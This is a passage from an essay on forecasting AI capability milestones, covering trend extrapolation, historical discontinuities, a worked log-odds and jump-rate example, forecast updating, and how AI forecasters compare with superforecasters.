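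Other cases don't fit this pattern. On three of Epoch AI's four measures, the pace of progress at least doubled around 2024. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy looks well ahead of even the faster trend in computer security. Revenue has no pass mark or ceiling, so neither can explain why the revenue forecast was so low.

METR's line is also less informative about short periods than it looks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out fifteen months later and was clearly more capable. With that much overlap, the estimates can't rule out a jump between the two models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the new estimates for 14 models generally fell within the old intervals, but this was a lenient test because the intervals were so wide. The evidence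 for steady growth over several years is good, but over a few months, steady growth and a series of jumps would look much the same.

### New methods and broken trends

Yudkowsky and others trust trends less, because a trend fitted before a new method exists can't include that method's effect. The clearest support comes from two extrapolations that gave absurd answers. One implied that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, and the other that GPT-4o would need 10²⁹ votes per problem to match o1. Both described the old method reasonably well. Forecasts of FrontierMath made before o3 were also far too low.

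The immediate jump from o1 was modest, and most of the later gap came from faster growth, which a forecaster could track once it had begun. Forecasts were much more accurate when made after a new method had produced scores, as in the second MATH round. An impressive new method can also lead people to expect too much progress, as when Hinton gave his advice about radiologists four years after AlexNet's success in image recognition.

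AI Impacts examined a larger sample, 38 trends from the history of technology, including the height of buildings and the price of books. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress. Of these, 39 were jumps of more than a century's progress, and they occurred in 15 of the trends. Many of the trends were too irregular for such a jump to mean much. Only ten events caused a jump of over a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend, and they affected 12 of the trends.

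The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this sample, a trend had on average one clear jump of that size per thousand years. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how the ten events came about, and some of them support the idea that a sudden jump can appear when steady improvement crosses a threshold. The first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. If it could have crossed an ocean, that speed would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ocean crossings. Aeroplanes got faster every year, but none had the range to cross the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the best liner, which put it some 350 years ahead of the trend.

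Intercontinental missiles were a similar case. A missile can reach another continent only if it flies extremely fast, so the first one to do so had to break the speed record for delivering weapons across the Atlantic by a huge margin. Grace argues that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this. A break in one trend may therefore be predictable from another.

Nuclear weapons are a better example of a real break. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They relied on a newly discovered source of energy, and the project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

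Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it by more than a century's worth of progress at that rate, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but the change in AI in 2024 looks like a small version of the same pattern.

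Because of its ten-year threshold, the study can't tell forecasters how often to expect the smaller jumps that matter for language models.

### Work that can be checked

A different interpretation is that the gains are large mainly where someone can check the answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. If so, models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks like planning a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also thinks the methods work on whatever people can definitely test. This alarms him because people can test whether an AI system has improved.

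Models' poor results at judging research proposals fit this interpretation, as does the fall in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon when software maintainers judged its work. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra compares AI progress on five kinds of task with her January forecasts. By August, progress was well ahead of forecast in mathematics, a little ahead in games, and roughly on schedule in video and event planning. As far as she knew, no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests. She had chosen milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI, so her list may understate the gap between mathematics and ordinary work.

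The broadest evidence comes from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023), the charitable funder that commissioned the 111 questions, reviewed the 69 that had clear outcomes by June 2023. Forecasters were predicting between six months and more than six years ahead. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that. The review found no overall bias in either direction.

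The review gives reasons to be cautious about this apparently strong evidence of a gap between test scores and everything else. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 had much time to affect anything outside the laboratories.

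The forecasts in the tournament weren't very accurate either. Their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a flat forecast, which treats every outcome in the range as equally likely, gets zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one. That share isn't necessarily poor, because even someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would beat a flat forecast only two times in three.

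Revenue is the strongest evidence that the gains extend beyond checkable work, because customers pay for much that no program can grade. It has also kept beating forecasts. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national income and employment by now.

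Difficulty checking the work also doesn't explain some of the slow cases. The difficult radiology cases had definite diagnoses, yet GPT-5 did badly on them in 2025. Waymo can count crashes, but cars and permits limit its growth. Conversely, written proofs were hard to check automatically in early 2025, yet models were writing gold-medal proofs by July.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI suggests a wider boundary in a May 2026 article listed in the organization's *AI in math*. Test designers could once create tasks that were text-only, short, easy to grade and done better by human experts, but now they have to give up at least one of these properties. By this account, experts may keep their lead on a task because it is long or involves more than text, even if its results are easy to grade. This fits the radiology result better than a boundary based on grading alone.

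Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The table supports the first claim. The second fits radiology and taxis but not revenue, as Epoch AI notes.

### What separates large errors from small ones

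The length of the horizon explains surprisingly little of the forecast error. The MATH forecasts of August 2021 were too low by 38 points for 2022, 49 for 2023, about 60 for 2024 and at least 43 for 2025. Most of the error was thus already present after ten months, and Steinhardt's forecast over almost the same horizon missed by only three points. Open Philanthropy found no strong evidence that forecasts for two years ahead were less accurate than those for less than one year ahead. But a long horizon leaves more room for error when the forecast is a date, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

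Recent scores from the newest method matter more. In the first stage of the XPT, around July 2022, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Minerva reached 50.3% at about the same time. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, the AI experts may have done better only because they heard about Minerva in time. The traders who forecast a nine-hour time horizon for August 2026 had recent scores and a clear trend, and the best model passed nine hours about six months early. Their error was small compared with those for the virology test or the Riemann hypothesis, where forecasters had nothing similar to extrapolate.

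Extra effort on one target can produce a result that forecasters wouldn't expect from the general trend. In the First World War, Germany built a gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record that AI Impacts could find was about one mile. The gun carried a small payload and could hit only something the size of a city, so Grace suspects engineers could have built it earlier but nobody had wanted it. OpenAI likewise moved thousands of agents to Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge spent about six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters who judged AI by what it had done with little effort on each problem were bound to underestimate what a concentrated attempt could do.

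A record that someone sets by choosing to improve one narrow measure doesn't necessarily mean that overall progress has sped up. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. In AI Impacts' data, single features of products, such as ship size, had 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures had 0.7. A benchmark is also a narrow measure that a company can choose to improve, so individual benchmarks probably jump more often than broad indices.

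People who know unpublished results have a large advantage in forecasting. A forecaster who had taken part in both Hypermind and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's second review that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The experts gave their 20% forecast for a Millennium problem between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). None of them could have seen the models that solved two of the problems in the following 15 months, but company staff knew more about what was coming.

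Todd's comparison fits this. He finds that heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promise within six months takes six to eighteen months. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast pure fantasy. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Most published researchers don't see the leading companies' unreleased models, though they may also have had a stricter idea of what counts as a solution.

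The resolution criteria can determine whether a forecast counts as wrong. In a comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explains that he and Yudkowsky first discussed whether the ability to win gold would exist by the end of 2025, and later whether a system built before that year's contest could win gold. If the ability had arrived that autumn, after the contest, each could have claimed to be right. The July result satisfied both versions. The wording still matters for the Millennium problems, as Mayland's 2% forecast for 2027 shows.

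### Why famous surprises are a biased sample

People write about forecasts that failed. Suppose forecasters are perfectly calibrated and give each of 100 events a 10% chance. About ten will happen, and a list of famous surprises will include only those. Judged by that list, the forecasters will look too cautious, although they made no mistake.

Selecting cases differently gives the opposite picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had graded five, of which one had come true. The other four were too optimistic: Hinton's about radiologists, and predictions that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than every human and join the workforce as agents. The correct prediction was the olympiad gold, credited to Yudkowsky, who had given it a probability of at least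 16% but never said it was likely. Predictions often become well known because they are extreme, so this list is as biased as a list of surprises.

Sets of questions written in advance are better evidence. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament showed no overall bias, while those in the XPT underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Open Philanthropy also mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 earlier AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. The tendency to underestimate AI may therefore be fairly recent, or specific to benchmarks.

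Even these sets are biased while some of their questions remain open. If an event forecast for 2030 happens early, the forecast is immediately known to be too slow, but a forecast that was too fast can't be identified until 2030. The virology, Millennium and Riemann forecasts are in the table only because the events came early, and all three would still be open if AI had progressed slowly.

Some forecasts that now look too fast have not yet reached their deadlines. The LEAP panel's median expert expected driverless cars to make 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. To reach that, the share would have to grow about tenfold from its early 2026 level.

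## How to allow for jumps in a forecast

A forecaster who wants to date expert level in one narrow field should start from a trend, since participants in the XPT couldn't beat the simple rule of continuing one. But extrapolation assumes continuity, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The forecaster has to add those separately:

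1. Name the test, the pass mark and the group of people whose results set it.
2. Find a related measure without a ceiling.
3. Fit a trend and turn it into a probability for each year.
4. Add the chance of a jump and the chance of a stall.
5. Check what the resolution criteria do to the date.
6. Update on a schedule, and score the forecasts.

In an invented example, a test of international tax law has 200 unpublished cases, each with one correct amount of tax due. Forty advisers with at least ten years' experience averaged 72%. The best AI score was 5% two years ago, 10% one year ago and 20% today. "Expert level" means scoring at least 72% on these cases. Matching the best adviser would need a separate forecast, with a later date.

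### Getting enough data

Even when a forecast has a clear target, the data may not be usable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the data behind such forecasts. Few systems had records of both capability and computing resources, new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale, and many results came from a few sources.

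The easiest way to improve a forecast for a new test is to run existing models on it, including old and weak ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that 12 well-chosen models predicted stronger models' results about as well as the full set of 47. The experts who predicted that the virology result would come after 2030 had no such scores.

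If nobody can run the test yet, a language model can guess the score from a description. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 guess the scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had achieved on many benchmarks. Its guesses were off by about 15 points on average, compared with 23 for always guessing the overall mean. Seven doctoral students who tried a small sample were off by about 20. Guesses that are off by 15 points can't predict precisely when models will pass a test, but they may be good enough to tell a test that models will soon pass from one they can barely start.

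The tax test also has a ceiling, so the second step is to find another measure. It could be METR's time horizon or the combined capability scale of Ho and colleagues, which predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks. The forecaster can extend the trend in general capability, which has many data points, and then use the scores of all models that have taken the tax test to estimate the score at each level of capability.

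### Extrapolation on a log-odds scale

An S-curve is awkward to extend by eye, but converting each score to log-odds turns it into a straight line:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

A score of 50% becomes 0, lower scores become negative and higher ones positive. The three tax scores become −2.94, −2.20 and −1.39, which is an average gain of about 0.78 a year. The target of 72% becomes +0.94, which is 2.33 above the latest score. Closing that gap would take three years at that pace.

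Other ways of extending the same three scores give very different dates. A straight line through the percentages gains 7.5 points a year and takes almost seven years to reach 72%. If the score keeps doubling every year, it reaches 72% in 22 months. Log-odds growth is close to doubling while scores are low and slows down near 100%, so it gives a date between the two.

The formula assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster should first rescale the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. If the answer key were wrong for a tenth of the tax cases, the ceiling would be 90%, and the same calculation would give a date about four months later.

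Trying more than one shape of curve is also worthwhile. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a symmetrical S-curve, a lopsided one and a straight line to the best score so far on each benchmark, and keeps whichever describes the data best. It treats a benchmark as saturated when scores are above 90%.

### How accurate these curves have been

The evidence that scores can be forecast is better for broad averages than for single tests. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) related models' scores on the BIG-Bench collection of tests to the computation used to train them. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues report in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) that Owen could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks.

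Ruan and colleagues did better on individual tasks by using a different predictor. They reduced 77 models' results on standard benchmarks to three underlying capabilities and related these to the log-odds of success on a new task. They fitted the curves to weaker models only, then used them to predict stronger models' results. This worked on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction. The method also predicted GPT-4's results as an agent (a model that acts over many steps) from models that scored much lower. The team published its curves in May 2024, and by September they had also proved accurate for 20 newer models.

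That is good evidence that abilities depend on one another in a regular way. It is weaker evidence about when abilities will appear, because the method needs a new model's scores on other benchmarks, which someone forecasting two years ahead doesn't have.

Pimpale and colleagues tested methods that can forecast benchmark scores from a date alone. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them on later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Predicting the best score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a general capability score first, and then using it to predict the benchmark score, reduced the error to 8.2 points. But some of their forecasts covered only two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a three-year forecast would be.

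They also published forecasts for January 2026, which can now be compared with the 2025 survey of 421 people and with the results:

| Benchmark | Fitted curve | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve did about as well as the survey on the first two and much worse on RE-Bench, where it was fitted to scores from only eight models. It predicted a score of 1, the human expert's level, around December 2026, about a year too late. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they were fitting the curve to language models from before the reasoning era and that their forecasts might be too conservative.

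A larger and newer test has the same weakness. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of open models to draw a line for each benchmark that 98% of models should score below, given their training computation. It then checked the line on models from the following few months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the line was within two percentage points of 98%. But an error of two points can mean twice as many models above the line as intended, and a line that ignored computation missed by only 3.6 points on average. On the hardest MATH problems, newer models kept beating the line with the same computation.

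Ho and colleagues extended the trend on their broad scale from September 2024, deliberately choosing the worst moment to forecast from, just before reasoning models appeared. Their forecast was only slightly too low over the next year. A forecaster should expect errors on a single narrow test to be closer to the 16-point error on Cybench.

### Adding a jump and a stall

The three-year date for the tax test is a median. If the forecaster gives a 50% chance that steady progress is at least as fast as the fitted 0.78 a year, and a 5% chance that it is at least three times as fast, the trend alone gives a 5% probability of expert level within one year and 50% within three. F(t) is this trend-only probability of expert level by year t. Its spread should cover only uncertainty about the steady pace, because the next step adds the chance of a jump, which would otherwise be counted twice.

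Now suppose jumps large enough to reach expert level at once arrive at an average rate of h a year. The chance that none arrives in t years is e^(−ht). AI misses expert level only if the trend falls short and no such jump comes, so

total probability = 1 − (1 − F(t)) × e^(−ht)

With h = 0.15, or about one jump every seven years, the probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.86 = 18% after one year and 1 − 0.50 × 0.64 = 68% after three years.

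A possible stall lowers the forecast probability. If there is a 20% chance that the trend flattens before it reaches expert level, 0.8 × F(t) replaces F(t), but jumps remain possible. The table's values for the other years are based on the assumption that the pace follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Years from now | Trend alone | With jumps | With jumps and a 20% chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
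| 1 | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| 2 | 27% | 46% | 42% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 78% | 90% | 82% |

Jumps matter most for early forecast dates. They more than triple the one-year probability but add only 12 percentage points to the five-year probability, since the trend would probably have reached the target by then anyway. The stall hardly changes the one-year probability and lowers the five-year probability by 8 points.

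A stall deserves a non-negligible probability. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's time horizons with two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The first passed its steepest point around the release of o1-preview, and the paper predicts that the second will do so soon. Capabilities would then level off unless there were another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A forecaster who was certain of this, and expected the plateau to be below 72%, would set F(t) to zero, which leaves a three-year probability of 36%, all of it from jumps.

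The plateau model and METR's exponential gave similar projections until July 2026, so data from before then are little help in choosing between them. In its November update, METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a plateau this year but not against one in 2028.

### What the formula assumes

The formula treats jumps and the trend as independent. They probably aren't, because money and talent speed up ordinary progress and also make new methods more likely. In the example, the trend alone gives 50% after three years and jumps alone give 36%. The combined probability could range from 50%, if jumps came only when the trend would have succeeded anyway, to 86%, if they came only when it would have failed. Assuming independence gives 68%, and a positive correlation would lower that a little.

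The other assumption is that one jump covers the whole gap, which in the example is 2.33 on the log-odds scale. Scores on single benchmarks have jumped that far before. The best published MATH score rose by 2.6 when Minerva came out, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record by at least 2.4, even using Epoch AI's lower figure. On a broad index, however, o1-preview's jump was equal to only about nine months of progress.

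Smaller jumps still bring the date forward, especially if faster progress follows. A break like the one in 2024, with nine months of progress at once and twice the old pace afterwards, would cut a three-year wait to a little over one year. The rate h should also rise as scores approach the target, because smaller jumps are then enough to reach it.

### Choosing the jump rate

A serious objection is that nobody can estimate h from a few cases that people remember because they were surprising. The figure of 0.15 comes from a single clear break in broad measures, in 2024, over the six and a half years since GPT-3 (1/6.5). A standard 90% interval for a rate based on one event in that time runs from about 0.01 to 0.7. Even that interval does not account for the break being smaller than the example requires, or for the fact that nobody would be making this calculation if the break had never happened.

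I think the objection is right about the number, but dropping the jump term doesn't avoid the problem. It sets h to zero, which is also an estimate, and the record gives little reason to prefer it. The better reply is to report a range. Including the 20% chance of a stall, the example gives:

| h | Within 1 year | Within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 9% | 48% |
| 0.15 | 17% | 62% |
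| 0.30 | 29% | 76% |

This shows how much of the forecast comes from data and how much is a guess about jumps. Forecasters can then test the guess by scoring it. If they apply h = 0.05 and h = 0.30 to many one-year questions like this one, the log scores will on average give ten-to-one evidence for the better rate after about 14 to 19 independent questions. AI milestones tend to arrive in clusters, so in practice it would take more questions.

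Forecasters disagree about how much past surprises should raise h. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports two views among specialists. Some count the underestimates of 2022 to 2026 as one large miss, because AI abilities rise together, and expect later forecasts to be better. Others suspect that in AI, reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws works better than the usual method of starting from a historical base rate. The first view supports a small increase in h, and the second supports a large one. Some forecasts were too high instead, but Epoch AI's reviewer of the 2025 survey didn't think forecasters as a whole should update much on those.

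### From the ability to the official result

The 62% is the probability that some system could pass the test within three years. A forecasting question usually requires more, such as a published result from a model that anyone can use. If that takes six months after the ability exists, the ability has to arrive within two and a half years, which has a probability of 53%. A 10% chance that nobody runs the test properly reduces this to 48%. The question's rules can therefore lower the forecast by almost as much as a plausible jump rate raises it, and the Clay Institute's two-year wait would lower it far more. It helps to publish separate probabilities for the ability and the official result.

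### Updating before the news arrives

A forecast should already include news that the forecaster expects. Suppose someone gives the tax test a 50% chance within three years. A major new model is due in the spring, and they think it has a 70% chance of scoring above 30%. If it does, they will raise their forecast to 74%. If it doesn't, they will lower it to 34%. Their forecast today should then be

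0.7 × 74% + 0.3 × 34% = 62%

The 50% forecast is inconsistent with their own expectations, and they gain nothing by waiting until spring to correct it. When the model comes out, they should change the forecast only to the extent that the result differs from what they expected. Good news then raises it by 12 points and bad news lowers it by 28, because they expected bad news less.

Yudkowsky's advice to feel the shock of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance follows the same principle. Less comfortably, the principle also requires forecasters who expected news by a certain date to lower their confidence in an imminent breakthrough if none comes. Those who never do this will always believe that a breakthrough is close.

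A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that a forecaster is reacting too late to predictable news. The Metaculus forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis moved earlier twice in the year before the proof. Two revisions are too few to prove much, but anyone who saw the first and expected another should have moved their own forecast earlier immediately.

Updating on a set schedule, say every three months and after each major release, keeps a forecaster from revising only when the headlines are dramatic. It also helps with false alarms. Ho and colleagues built an alarm for a doubling in the pace of progress and tested it on simulated data. It usually caught a real doubling within two or three months, but it went off in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. If the chance of a real doubling is 15%, then even if the alarm catches every one, an alarm means only about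 a one in three chance that progress has sped up. An alarm therefore justifies raising the forecast and checking again next quarter.

### Whether AI forecasters help

AI systems can now do much of this work, and on ordinary questions they are about as good as the best human forecasters. The main evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute updates every two weeks with 500 new yes-or-no questions, half from data series such as interest rates and half from prediction markets. Because different forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty.

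In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 on ForecastBench and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the projected date, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

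People had expected this to take longer. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the LEAP results published that February showed that the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The comparison slightly favours the straight-line forecast, because drawing level is easier than winning. Even so, simple extrapolation of recent scores seems to have done better than people's judgement here too.

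In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the result means. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, in which people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also considers many of the questions too easy to answer by looking up data. Finally, it complains of copying, because GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when the model received those prices along with the questions.

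The company has a stake in the answer, but the objections are mostly sound. The institute says that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On copying, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten the market price they were given. That includes the superforecasters' median, so the finding doesn't show that people forecast better than models.

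Contests with live opponents avoid relying on old human scores. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. In summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026), though four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches but no longer thinks they are easy to dismiss.

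None of this shows that AI forecasters are good at predicting AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that early in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute said the system just raises all its AI estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

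Language models seem to have difficulty forecasting scientific breakthroughs in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 picked the right approach behind a future advance from multiple-choice options 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen, the leading models were right between 44% and 53% of the time, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

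Models can also be too confident that rapid growth will continue. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of possible values instead of a yes or no. They used series that grow faster and faster and may then break, including house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation, and 1,339 measles outbreaks in American states. More capable models forecast measles better two weeks ahead but worse 16 to 20 weeks ahead. They recognised the growth but extended it too confidently, so the top of their range was far too high. One model, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

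When growth followed a straight line, the more capable models did better even if a crash came afterward. The failure also disappeared when Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers. ForecastBench had only yes-or-no questions at the time of the July announcement, so parity there is no evidence that the problem has gone away.

METR's time horizon is a series of this kind, with exponential growth that might break. An AI forecaster given only the numbers may therefore give too little weight to a stall, while one that answers "Will AI do this by 2028?" from base rates may give too little weight to a jump. It is safer to use AI to find recent scores, fit several curves and read the resolution criteria, and to set the jump rate and the stall probability by hand. Adding more systems is no substitute for choosing good ones. In Wilson's data, the ten best bots nearly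 matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points a question.
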